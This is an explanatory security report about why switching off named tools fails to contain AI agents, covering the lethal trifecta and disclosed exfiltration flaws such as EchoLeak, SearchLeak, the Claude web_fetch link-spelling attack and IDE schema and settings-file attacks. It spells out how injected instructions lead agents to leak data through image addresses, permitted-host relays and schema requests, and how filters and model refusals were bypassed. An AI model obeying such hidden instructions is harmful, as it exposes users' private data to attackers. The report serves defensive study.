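# Why disabling named features does not contain an AI agent

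## What a feature switch controls and what an agent can cause

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act through tools. The model itself only produces text. When that text has the form of a request to use a tool, such as to read a file, fetch a web page or run a command, the software carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next piece of text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines agents in much the same way, as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools and leaves it some discretion in using them.

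An agent runs inside a host application, such as a chat client like ChatGPT or a code editor like Visual Studio Code. Besides running the agent, the host application formats and displays text, loads pictures, opens files and reads settings. Its maker builds in some of the agent's tools, and users add others through extensions or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool available in a single session, and it listed 143.

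Much of what an agent reads, such as web pages, emails and bug reports, was written by strangers. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in such material, and the agent follows them as though its user had given them. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, traces the weakness to the way models take in text in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Everything ends up in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and a model cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Willison named prompt injection after an older attack on databases, but the similarity is limited. Attacks on conventional software exploit a parser that fails to keep code and data apart, whereas in an agent, as *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out, nobody has defined that separation.

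Filtering the input does not solve the problem either. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now resemble a con artist's pretexts more than blunt commands, and filters placed in front of the agent usually miss them. One attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 worked against ChatGPT in half of the test runs. Attackers usually aim for exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone not entitled to it. Cautious users and employers therefore look for features to turn off.

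### What a switch does

A feature switch is a setting that turns a named product feature or tool on or off. Switches that look the same can work in quite different ways. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes two kinds of denial. A rule that names a whole tool removes the tool from the model's context. A rule that names a narrower pattern, such as one family of shell commands, leaves the tool in place and blocks matching calls. In Pi, an agent framework that *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) analyses, a disabled tool keeps its registered definition, but the framework rejects direct calls to it until someone enables it again. Other switches only remove a button from the user interface.

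The weakest kind of switch is an instruction in the prompt. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes experiments in which one product, OpenAI's Codex, had no flag for disabling its file-patching tool. The experimenters instead told the model not to use the tool, which they call "soft enforcement". The model mostly obeyed, calling the tool less than 1% of the time, but the experimenters warn that this figure counts only calls to that tool and does not measure whether the model respected the restriction in other ways.

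A settings page may not list everything either. In Visual Studio Code, users tick and untick tools in a panel, but the documentation page *Use tools with agents* notes that the panel's entries for the tools built into the Copilot agent are read-only. According to the same documentation page, ticking a tool lets the agent request it, but the user may still have to confirm each call.

In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) sorts actions into four nested sets. The widest contains every action whose tool the software has registered. The second contains only those whose target the running system can reach, the third only those that policy would also admit, and the innermost only those the agent can execute right now. A switch can shrink the innermost set without changing the others. Santos-Grueiro adds that a single tool, especially a shell, can touch many resources and cause many effects.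 The list of tools, which is what the switch works on, is therefore a poor guide to the effects an agent can cause.

A feature switch also works on only one part of the product at a time. Anthropic's help page *Create and edit files with Claude* describes a switch for network egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox (the closed-off environment in which Claude runs code). Injected instructions could lead Claude to send data out, and according to the page, turning egress off "eliminates this risk entirely". A note further down adds that MCP connections can still communicate whatever the setting. The two statements are compatible because the switch governs the sandbox and MCP connections run outside it, but a reader who stopped at the first would misunderstand what is closed. The Claude Desktop documentation describes a similar gap. Its egress allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with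 everything else refused, covers web fetching and shell traffic from the sandbox but not web searches that run on the model provider's own servers.

### The effective action space

The user wants to know whether some effect can still happen, such as a private file ending up on a stranger's server. The effective action space is everything an agent can cause, including what other software does in response to its output. The following graph is this report's own illustration of the idea, though several published methods resemble it.

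A graph that starts from the agent can show its effective action space. The other nodes are the tools the agent still has, the components that react to the output of those tools, and the effects on the outside world. The agent's ordinary written reply counts as a tool here, although no settings page lists it. An arrow from one node to another means the first can trigger the second. An effect belongs to the effective action space if a chain of arrows leads from the agent to it.

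Let *S* be the set of nodes and arrows that a group of switches removes. The switches block an effect *e* only if every path from the agent to *e* passes through something in *S*. Graph theorists call such a set a cut, and the path-cutting test checks whether *S* is one.

Suppose an agent in a code editor with a chat window can browse, write files and reply to the user. The user turns browsing off to stop all requests to outside servers. The chat window still loads any images that a reply refers to. The editor also still reads the project's files, and if a file names a schema (a description of a data format) stored at a web address, the editor fetches it.

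| Path from the agent to an outside server | Browsing on | Browsing off |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool → server | open | cut |
| Reply → chat window loads an image → server | open | open |
| File-writing tool → editor reads the file and fetches a schema → server | open | open |
| Open paths | 3 | 2 |

The switch worked as labelled, but the effect the user wanted to prevent is still possible. An attacker who knows the product needs only one path and will use whichever is left, so going from three paths to two does not cut the risk by a third. Turning off images as well would leave the file path open. Preventing the effect requires closing all three paths or blocking outgoing requests at the point where they meet.

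The test has two weaknesses. First, an arrow records only a possibility, so a path may be useless in practice because a human must approve one of its steps or because it carries too little data to matter. Counting such a path makes a defender too cautious. Second, an arrow may be missing, which is worse because the defender then concludes that an effect is blocked when it is not. In computer security, the question of whether anyone can list all the arrows dates to 1973, when Butler Lampson posed it as the confinement problem.

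Published methods mostly draw the graph between tools. Invariant Labs (2025), a security company, builds a "flow graph" of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, and marks each tool by how far to trust it, how sensitive its data are and whether data could leave through it. The company looks beyond single tools because an agent may combine them in any way at run time, so the analyst has to consider every subset. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) works backwards from the dangerous tools. It links two tools when the output of one can serve as input to the other, or when one can store something that the other later reads. The second kind of link is easy to overlook because the two calls may be far apart. The method deliberately draws too many links, then uses a language model to discard the implausible chains. *PACE* (2026) comes closest to the test above, since it computes a minimum cut over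 an agent's data paths to decide which ones to sever. Its check on where data came from is approximate and does not cover data that the model has paraphrased, translated or broken into fragments.

Takashita's inventory of 143 tools gives some idea of how the test comes out on a real product. The agent sorted its tools into ten classes of effect, such as writing a file, reaching the network or contacting a person. For each class, Takashita then removed, on paper, every tool that declared that effect, except the shell. Five of the ten effects remained reachable through the shell. The other five did not, because they needed a credential that the shell lacked. Removing only the shell blocked one effect, reading secrets stored in the environment. To block the other four effects the shell could reach, a defender would have had to remove both the shell and the named tools.

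The inventory covers only one session of one product, and the agent sorted the tools itself from their descriptions. It also ignores the permission prompts that preceded some calls. These limits make it a weak measurement, but it still shows convincingly that removing a tool is different from removing an effect. Anthropic also notes in its own documentation that restricting the web-fetching tool does not prevent network access while the shell remains allowed.

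### The lethal trifecta

Only some of the effects an agent can cause are leaks, which security analysts describe in terms of sources and sinks. A source is where sensitive or untrusted data enters a system, and a sink is where data can leave or cause an effect. OpenAI applies these terms to agents, saying that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent (the source) and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (the sink), such as following a link or sending information to a third party.

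Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the best-known version of this analysis, and in effect it splits the source into untrusted content and private data. An agent is open to data theft when it can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The untrusted content supplies the attacker's instructions, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the outside communication delivers it. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails.

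Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the observation into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of the three properties in any one session. In Meta's example, a spam message instructs an assistant that can read and reply to a user's email to gather private mail and forward it. The designer can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or require that it send only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft.

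The first two remedies take away most of the reason for having an email assistant, which largely explains why defenders tend to choose the third. Access to private data is, as Willison says, one of the most common purposes of tools. Untrusted content gets in wherever a stranger can write something the agent will read. Some vendors do try to keep it out. When the security company Zenity reported a leak involving Cursor, a code editor, Cursor advised users to connect only MCP servers that access trusted content. Willison's running list, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, includes the exchange and calls this pretty difficult, given how many ways there are for an attacker's text to get in. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI Help* that the agent's means of sending data out is "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making the product much less useful. Ordinary software can also enforce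 this restriction with fixed rules, so the defence does not rely on the judgement of a model that the attacker may already have misled. Most vendors who fixed the leaks on Willison's earlier list did so by restricting how data could leave.

But Willison also writes that the ways in which a tool might send data out are "almost limitless", including a request to load an image or a link for the user to click. "Easiest" seems to mean that users lose little usefulness when these routes are removed, even though finding them all is hard. The third part of the trifecta is present whenever some path in the whole graph leads from the agent to a place an attacker can watch, so it is not a single feature that a designer can tick off.

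A disclosure from May 2026 shows that an agent can cause more than its listed features suggest. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent send email without approval, but only to the user's own inbox, which would hardly count as external communication on a list of features. Yet the emails could contain images from outside servers, and opening such an email triggered requests that could carry data to an attacker.

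Meta's wording of the third property, "change state or communicate externally", is wider than Willison's for a related reason. A change of state is a side effect, and it can carry information to any outsider able to observe it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for a ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound requests, advises workplace administrators not to enable an app's write actions unless they have good reason to think that a malicious party cannot see the result. The page also says that blocking the ways data can leave does not prevent the injection itself. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer.

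### Two reasons to contain an agent

The trifecta assumes that an outsider steers the agent, but an agent can also do harm that no outsider asked for. NIST's notice lists these two dangers separately. The first includes hostile inputs, poisoned training data and backdoors planted in a model. The second comes from uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens a system, for example because they follow an instruction literally but defeat its purpose, or pursue objectives their developers did not intend.

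The second danger commonly takes the form of a simple mistake. Visual Studio Code's *Using tools with agents* recommends giving a planning agent search and web tools but not edit tools or the terminal, so that it doesn't edit files by accident. Removing only the edit tools would not prevent this, because the agent could still write files through the terminal.

The two reasons sometimes call for different defences. Keeping untrusted content away from an agent greatly reduces the risk from outsiders but doesn't help when the model misreads its task. Closing every path to the outside stops exfiltration, but the agent can still delete a project's files. Meta says that its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. A defender worried about both outsiders and mistakes has to apply the test to more effects, including ones that never leave the machine.

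The graph stays the same whatever started the agent, because its arrows show what can trigger what. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly separates injection analysis, which covers what can reach the agent, from containment, which covers what the affected process can reach afterwards. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) makes the most cautious assumption, that the model may cooperate fully with an attacker. Its main safeguard is a compiler that checks all code the agent submits before any of it runs, and that check has to hold whether the model is misaligned, misled by an injection or malicious from the start.

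## Images and links that the display fetches

The chat window in the earlier example kept loading images after the user turned off browsing. Web pages routinely load images from other servers, which causes little trouble when the page's author chose them. In a chat client, the images are chosen by a language model that may have just read a stranger's instructions.

### How a picture's address carries data

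Models usually write their replies in Markdown, a plain-text notation that uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and images. To show an image, the model includes the image's web address in the Markdown. The chat client converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, and a browser displays the result. (Many desktop apps contain a browser for this purpose.) The HTML gives only the image's address, so the browser fetches the image, without any action by the user. It looks up the host name in the address, connects to that host's server and sends a request containing the rest of the address. The server returns an image and the browser displays it.

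The part of the address after the host name can hold almost any text. It usually has a path, which looks like a folder and file name, and sometimes a query string, a list of values that ordinary sites use for settings such as picture size. Neither has to match anything stored on the server, so whoever runs it can answer every request with the same picture and read the requested addresses in the server's log afterwards. An attacker therefore only has to get the model to write private text into the address of an image on the attacker's server. The picture can be a single transparent pixel, as trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* points out, so nothing looks wrong on the screen.

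The agent's log contains no tool call for this request because the model only wrote a reply. If the log keeps replies, one of them will contain an image. The user's browser sent the request afterwards, so a company that monitors only the traffic leaving its agent's servers will not see the request either.

Messaging apps such as Slack and Microsoft Teams also fetch addresses to preview links. When a message contains a link, the app often shows a small card with the linked page's title and a picture. To make the card, the app or a server belonging to its maker requests the page before anyone clicks the link. If an agent wrote the message and an injected instruction determined the address, the preview request delivers whatever data the address contains to the server at that address. The agent's log may show the call that posted the message, but it will not show the preview request.

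trackr.live adds code editors, terminals and ticketing systems to the programs that might fetch an address from an agent's output. A developer whose agent returns only plain text may therefore still have a leak, depending on where the text ends up. The published evidence for link previews is thinner than for images, however. A Teams preview service did play a part in one of the best-known attacks, EchoLeak, but there it relayed a request for an image.

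### From links that users click to images that load themselves

Some attacks work only if the user clicks a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, that became known in February 2024. A phishing email caused Copilot to search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in characters that the user could not see. Clicking the link sent the data out. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer making links clickable.

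An attacker who uses an image does not have to wait for a click. *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates this on Sourcegraph's coding agent, Amp Code. In one demonstration, Amp visited a web page with hidden instructions to "backup" the conversation to another site by displaying an image. In another, the instructions were in a comment in a source file. Amp read a type of file that developers use to store passwords and access keys, then leaked its contents through an image. The underlying model tended to refuse requests to read and leak secrets, but Rehberger found a wording that got past the refusals.

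The second demonstration is more worrying because the attacker was not limited to data already in the conversation. Rehberger contacted Sourcegraph on 14 June 2025, and the company quickly fixed the flaw, though the post does not describe the change. Other vendors have been slower to treat such reports as flaws. In November 2025, according to Willison, a researcher said he had reported image leaks in Google's Antigravity coding environment and Google had classed them as intended behaviour. Google's page for bug hunters, however, listed data exfiltration among the known issues the company was working to fix.

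### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

EchoLeak is more informative about defences, because Microsoft already had several in place. The flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws, was again in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by drawing on their mail, files and chats. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email them. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) explains how Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, exploited this.

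The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier meant to detect prompt injection, but the email was worded as though addressed to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through. Later the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions and writes an answer containing an image whose address includes the most sensitive material in Copilot's context. The employee's browser requests the image, and the request carries the data out. Copilot also follows an instruction not to mention the email, so the answer gives no hint of the email's role.

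Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee does not have to open the email or follow a link. But the employee still has to ask Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email. To make this likely, Aim Labs wrote an email that covered many workplace topics.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send email on its own. As far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

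Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to do anything, and published an advisory on 11 June. The advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, describes an "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but nobody has found evidence that criminals used it.

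Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. This seems too strong, because the only known thefts were the researchers' own tests and the 2024 flaw had already leaked data from the same product. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either depended on a user pointing the chatbot at a malicious resource or were tightly limited in what they could leak. But Rehberger, discussing the Amp attack, says he had been demonstrating leaks without human involvement for more than two years.

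A year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis described another way to extract data from Copilot in *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026). The attack used the enterprise search page, which accepts a search query as part of its web address. Copilot treated the query as instructions, so an attacker could put the injection inside a link to a genuine Microsoft site, which careful users and phishing filters were unlikely to catch. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and write an email's title into the address of an image. Titles are worth stealing because some contain one-time security codes. Varonis says the same method could have reached calendars and company files, although its worked example takes only a title.

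The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June. Microsoft rated it critical, though the numerical scores were more moderate. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its own servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, mentions no reports of active exploitation.

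### Removing image markup

The obvious defence is to remove images and links from the model's reply before the user's browser acts on them. Microsoft tried this in both cases. In EchoLeak, Copilot removed outside links and images written in the most common Markdown form, but missed another form that puts the address elsewhere in the text. Ravia lists several variations that got through. Such a filter has to cover every form that the display will accept, and the people who write it may not have written the display.

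SearchLeak exposed a timing flaw in how Copilot displayed replies. The page wrapped each reply so that the browser would treat any HTML as plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing it. Chat clients show a reply while the model is still writing, so the browser requested the image before the page applied the wrapping. Varonis recommends cleaning the output as it is displayed instead of afterwards.

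Displaying no outside images is safer than trying to filter out the bad ones. Google did this as an immediate fix for AI Studio, its site for developers, by showing image tags as text. However, users also lose the images they wanted.

A filter also can't reliably detect stolen data by how an address looks. In SearchLeak, the address contained readable words separated by underscores, so a search for random-looking strings would have found nothing. Some legitimate charting services put a long encoded description of the chart in the address, and according to trackr.live, these services tend to be the largest source of false alarms.

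### Content security policies

A content security policy is a list of permitted hosts that a website sends to the browser along with a page. The browser blocks images from any other host, so the policy works without having to recognise the markup the model wrote. In EchoLeak, the image got past Copilot's filter, but the policy at first stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server.

Aim Labs then searched the permitted hosts for one that would fetch another address on request. A SharePoint service did so, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams preview service needed no such step. The browser contacted Microsoft's server, as the policy allowed, and that server contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The policy governs only what the browser loads, so it had no effect on the server's request.

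SearchLeak used Bing's image search in the same way. The list of permitted image hosts that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. A year after EchoLeak, a relay of the same type was still available to anyone who read the list and tried its entries.

A permitted host can also be dangerous without relaying anything. Salesforce's policy for its Agentforce product still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. Willison recounted in September 2025 that researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and received details of sales leads. Salesforce corrected the list and added a mechanism to stop its agents from producing links to untrusted domains. In January 2026 Willison described a leak from the email app Superhuman, whose policy allowed images from a Google host. The same host serves Google Forms, which will store data sent in an image request. Instructions injected through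 an email caused the app to copy the contents of dozens of messages into an attacker's form. Superhuman issued a fix.

The policy still helps despite these failures, since in EchoLeak it forced the attackers to find an additional flaw. But its protection depends on how well whoever wrote the list understood what every permitted host can do. trackr.live suggests permitting specific resources that the company owns, such as its own image store, rather than a large shared host. Browsers enforce this imperfectly, because after a redirect they check the host but ignore the path. The article also suggests first running the policy in a mode that reports violations without blocking them, so the company can build its list from the images people actually load.

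### Image proxies and confirmation prompts

An image proxy is a server that fetches every picture from its original host on the client's behalf. This hides the user's network address from that host and lets the content security policy allow images only from the proxy. Reddy and Gujral list an image proxy, along with a strict policy, as a way to block image requests to an attacker's server.

A proxy prevents data leaks only if it also restricts which addresses it fetches. A proxy that requests any address it receives still passes the data in that address to the attacker and hides only the user's network address. The Teams and Bing services worked as this type of proxy, though Microsoft had built them for other purposes.

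The remaining option is to ask the user before opening a link. A prompt stops requests that nobody intended, and it would have made EchoLeak require a click. But the protection then depends on the user noticing something wrong in the address. In the 2024 Copilot attack the data was invisible, and SearchLeak began with a link to a real Microsoft site. Users also tire of prompts. Anthropic says it built an automatic approval mode for Claude Code partly to reduce "approval fatigue", and there is no obvious reason why people would read link prompts more carefully than permission prompts.

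A confirmation prompt can help only with requests that wait for approval. In SearchLeak, the user chose to open the first link, but the browser sent the data in an image request without asking.

### Fetching a link as a tool

An agent can also open links itself. In Reprompt, an earlier flaw that Varonis found in the consumer version of Copilot, Copilot made the outgoing requests itself, without an image. It had a check against leaks, but according to trackr.live, the check applied only to the first request. When an agent fetches links through a tool, the maker at least has one place to enforce a rule, and each request is logged.

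Claude opens web pages with a tool called web_fetch, which Anthropic restricts according to where an address came from. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a documentation page for developers, describes the rule as it stood before a researcher found a gap in it in 2026. Claude could open an address only if it had already appeared in the conversation, either in a user's message, in the result of a tool run by the developer's software, or in the results of an earlier web search or fetch.

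The usual attack tells the model to add private data to the end of an attacker's address and then visit it. The combined address has not appeared before, so the software refuses to open it, even if the injection has completely misled the model. Willison (2025) considered this the most protective part of the design, but noticed that many applications paste untrusted text into what Claude's API treats as a user message. The software could then accept an attacker's address as one the user supplied. Anthropic acknowledged a "residual risk" and suggested that developers worried about exfiltration disable the tool, limit the number of fetches or allow only domains known to be safe.

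Ayush Paul published an attack on the rule on 9 July 2026. White Cloud Security's *The AI Is Now an Attack Surface* (2026) makes clear that it concerned the ordinary Claude chat assistant, which remembers facts about its user, and not Claude Code. Paul built a website that looked like a coffee shop's to human visitors but showed Claude a different page. On that page, he asked Claude to identify its user by following links. Each link stood for a letter and led to a page of links for the next letter.

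Every address Claude requested had appeared on a page it had already fetched, so every request satisfied the rule. But the links it chose spelled out the answer, which Paul could read in the server's log. The site received Paul's name, employer and home town this way. Claude had worked out the home town from the name of a hackathon that Paul had started at school, so the leak included an inference as well as facts stored in Claude's memory.

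Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally, according to Willison (2026). It fixed the problem by stopping web_fetch from following links in the pages it fetches, so the tool can open only addresses that the user supplies or a web search returns. Paul raised the untested possibility that an attacker could get a malicious page to rank well in searches about a topic in the news. Claude might then open the page, but it could no longer follow its links.

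Developers who build their own products on Claude do not automatically get the stricter rule. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the documentation, uses Claude Opus 5.5 in its examples, so it is more recent than Paul's attack. It still lists addresses from earlier fetches as permitted by default, though a newer setting lets developers exclude them. The tool now also refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or access key, unless that credential is in the developer's standing instructions or the text of a user's message. This check would not have stopped Paul's site, which collected ordinary personal facts one letter at a time.

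The Chinese edition also describes how another tool can bypass the ban on addresses that Claude makes up. If the developer's software runs code that Claude has written, the code can print such an address, which comes back in a tool result. The address has now appeared in the conversation, so web_fetch may open it. By default, web_fetch accepts addresses from the results of all tools that the developer's software runs, but developers can exclude particular tools.

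## Schemas and settings that the editor acts on

An agent's maker can put a rule on a tool that opens links, such as web_fetch. In a code editor, the agent may not need such a tool. It can write a file, and the editor may contact a server as soon as it reads the file.

### How writing a file becomes a network request

Programs keep many of their settings in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. A JSON schema describes what a given kind of JSON file should contain, including each expected name, its allowed values and a short explanation. According to Microsoft's *Editing JSON with Visual Studio Code*, the editor uses the schema to suggest entries as the user types, underline mistakes in red and explain a name when the pointer rests on it.

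Schemas for common files come with the editor, with an extension or from SchemaStore, a public catalogue. JetBrains' *JSON*, a help page for its IntelliJ IDEA editor, describes a similar arrangement. A JSON file can also give the web address of its own schema. This is not part of the official JSON Schema specification, and Microsoft describes it as a convention of Visual Studio Code (VS Code). If schema downloads are on, the editor fetches the schema from that address without asking.

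A schema's address, like an image's, can hold almost any text. An injected agent that has read a private file can write a JSON file whose schema address contains the private text. When the editor requests the schema, it sends that text to whoever runs the server. The agent has used only its file-reading and file-writing tools, both of which the user allowed. Its log shows those two calls but not the editor's request.

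INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49150* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records this flaw in Cursor. Before version 0.51.0, Cursor downloaded schemas by default, so its agent could trigger a request to any address by editing a JSON file. The flaw scored 5.9 out of 10, which is medium severity. OSV's *CVE-2025-53097* covers the same behaviour in Roo Code, a coding agent that runs inside VS Code, and rates it moderate because the attacker must already be able to submit prompts to the agent. That requirement lowers the rating too much, because coding agents read other people's code, which can contain injected prompts. EchoLeak, which became public on the same day as the Cursor flaw, also depended on an injection but scored 9.3.

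### Approval that arrives after the effect

Many coding agents show the user a diff, a side-by-side view of the old and new versions, and save the change only if the user accepts it. *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Ari Marzouk, the security researcher who investigated these flaws, found that this preview did not stop the schema request. The editor probably treats the proposed text as an open JSON document and fetches its schema as usual. If the user then rejects the change, it is never saved to disk, but the server has already received the data.

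Even a user who read the whole change and rejected it would lose the data here, whereas confirmation prompts usually fail because people stop reading them. The preview would have been safe only if the editor had displayed the text without acting on it.

In Manual mode, Claude Code still shows the side-by-side comparison before it asks for permission, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code in VS Code*. The editor's schema settings determine whether showing a JSON file this way can cause a network request, and Claude Code's permission modes do not control those settings.

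### The IDEsaster disclosures

Marzouk published the findings in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster, after "integrated development environment" (IDE), the usual term for a code editor with tools for building and testing programs. The Hacker News reports that Marzouk found more than 30 vulnerabilities in six months of work, 24 of which had received CVE identifiers. Every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Amazon's Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, JetBrains' Junie, Cline and Claude Code.

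The 100% result is a little less sweeping than it sounds, because many of these products share an editor and their test results are therefore not independent. Cursor and Kiro are modified versions of VS Code, while Copilot and Roo Code run inside it. Marzouk observed the schema request in VS Code, JetBrains editors and Zed. A risky feature in one of these editors turns up in every agent product that uses it, so a developer gains little by switching to another agent in the same editor.

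The vendors handled the schema request differently. Cursor turned schema downloads off by default, which stops the editor from making the request no matter how the agent came to write the file. This badly affected some users. In *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a developer complained of losing suggestions and explanations even in the most ordinary project files. VS Code had by then added a setting that lists trusted domains for schemas, but Cursor had not adopted it. A Cursor employee suggested turning downloads on only for trusted projects. The developer replied that the agent could still read files anywhere on the machine and send them out from a trusted project. The employee agreed that the per-project setting was "not a full security control" and that a list of domains was the proper solution.

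Such a list would restore most of the lost convenience, since many common schemas come from a few public hosts. It would also have the same weakness as the image policies in EchoLeak, where one permitted host that forwarded requests was enough to defeat them. An egress allowlist for all of the editor's traffic would also cover schema requests.

Roo Code version 3.20.3 fixed a search tool that had ignored the user's instruction to stay within the project folder. The fix reduced what a hijacked agent could read, but it did not block the schema request. Private files inside the project, such as those holding access keys, would have remained exposed. As OSV notes, users could turn off schema downloads in VS Code, but the downloads were on by default.

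Anthropic addressed its part of the findings with a security warning in *Add Claude Code to your IDE*. The warning said that with automatic edits on, Claude Code might change configuration files that the editor executes, which could bypass the permission prompts for shell commands. This response is partly defensible because Anthropic does not make VS Code and cannot change how the editor handles schemas, whereas Cursor ships its own editor. But a warning protects only the people who read it and change how they work.

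### Settings files that start programs

The other main groups of IDEsaster flaws let an attacker run programs on the developer's machine. Some editor settings specify a program for the editor to run, such as one that checks code for mistakes. If the agent can edit the settings file, an injected instruction can make the agent specify a different program there, which the editor then runs. Turning off the agent's shell does not prevent this because the editor starts the program.

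These attacks generally require the agent to save changes without asking. The Hacker News says that agents automatically approve writes inside the project folder by default, but Roo Code had automatic approval off by default, according to its own security advisory, *Potential Remote Code Execution via .code-workspace* (mrubens, 2025).

The same advisory shows why protecting one settings file is not enough. Roo Code already asked before changing anything in the folder where VS Code keeps a project's settings. But VS Code also accepts settings from workspace files, which can group several folders into one project. Roo Code did not protect these files, so the agent could write settings there that had the same effect. Version 3.26.0 added workspace files to the protected list.

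A list of protected names fails if it misses a file, and it can also fail if the agent and the operating system compare names differently. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) describes a case-sensitive check in Cursor that ran on computers with case-insensitive file systems. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could get past the check and change a protected file. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7.

Amazon had to return to the problem in Kiro. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division that credits Marzouk among others, says that a version released in August 2025 began asking for confirmation before the agent made changes to Kiro's settings files that could run code. This applied only in Supervised mode, and the more independent Autopilot mode did not change. Ten months later, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) disclosed that in all versions before 0.11, Kiro's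 file-writing tool could still change files containing commands that the editor runs when someone opens the folder.

Lists of protected files have grown well beyond editor settings. The coding agent from the data company Snowflake, according to its *Permission modes* documentation, requires approval for changes to editor settings, workspace files, the records of the version-control system Git, package lists and the project files of several programming languages. Other software acts on many of these files when a developer installs, builds or commits something. Each addition is sensible, but the list has to cover the files used by every program in the developer's toolchain.

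According to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), VS Code has required confirmation by default since September 2025 before its agent edits common system folders, files outside the project or "dotfiles", whose names begin with a dot and which often hold settings. Users can add their own file patterns.

Anthropic has also gone further than its original warning. *Choose a permission mode* says that Claude Code never automatically approves writes to "protected paths", except in the mode that skips permission checks and in some planning sessions where that mode is available. Elsewhere, Anthropic's documentation says these paths include the settings folders of VS Code and JetBrains editors. This protection matters more than it would have in 2025, because recent versions of the VS Code extension normally start in Auto mode, where Claude edits most project files without asking. The JetBrains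 documentation still includes Anthropic's warning about configuration files, which is reasonable given how other vendors' lists have failed.

Requiring the agent to ask before writing a file works reasonably well for settings, since the editor starts the program only after the file has changed. It does little about schemas, because any JSON file can name one. The agent would interrupt its user constantly if it had to ask before writing JSON, and the editor would still request the schema when it previewed the change. A defender has to control the schema download or, in a system that tracks data with security labels, treat the file write as a sink.

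Restricted Mode, an older VS Code defence against projects from strangers, prevents code in a folder from running automatically until the user declares the folder trustworthy. This does not help much with agents. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* says that agents will not run in an untrusted folder, and Claude Code's extension does not work in Restricted Mode either. To use the agent, the developer must therefore trust the folder, which lifts the restriction on automatic execution. That trust also covers anything the agent later writes there.

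Trusting a project can be dangerous even before the agent has written anything. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed in June that the software behind Amazon Q's editor plugins could automatically run commands from a malicious project's configuration files once the user had trusted the project. GitHub (2026) reports that VS Code's June 2026 releases made it easier to delay that decision by letting people browse a new folder before trusting it, which helps someone who only wants to read the code.

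### Adding the editor to the threat model

Earlier analyses of how attackers could exploit coding agents considered injections that misuse the agent's tools or change its own settings. Marzouk also considers the editor underneath the agent. In an interview with The Hacker News, Marzouk said that AI editors "effectively ignore the base software" and treat its features as safe "because they've been there for years". Downloading a schema was fairly harmless when a human wrote the file, but it became a way to leak data when agents that strangers can influence started writing files next to private ones.

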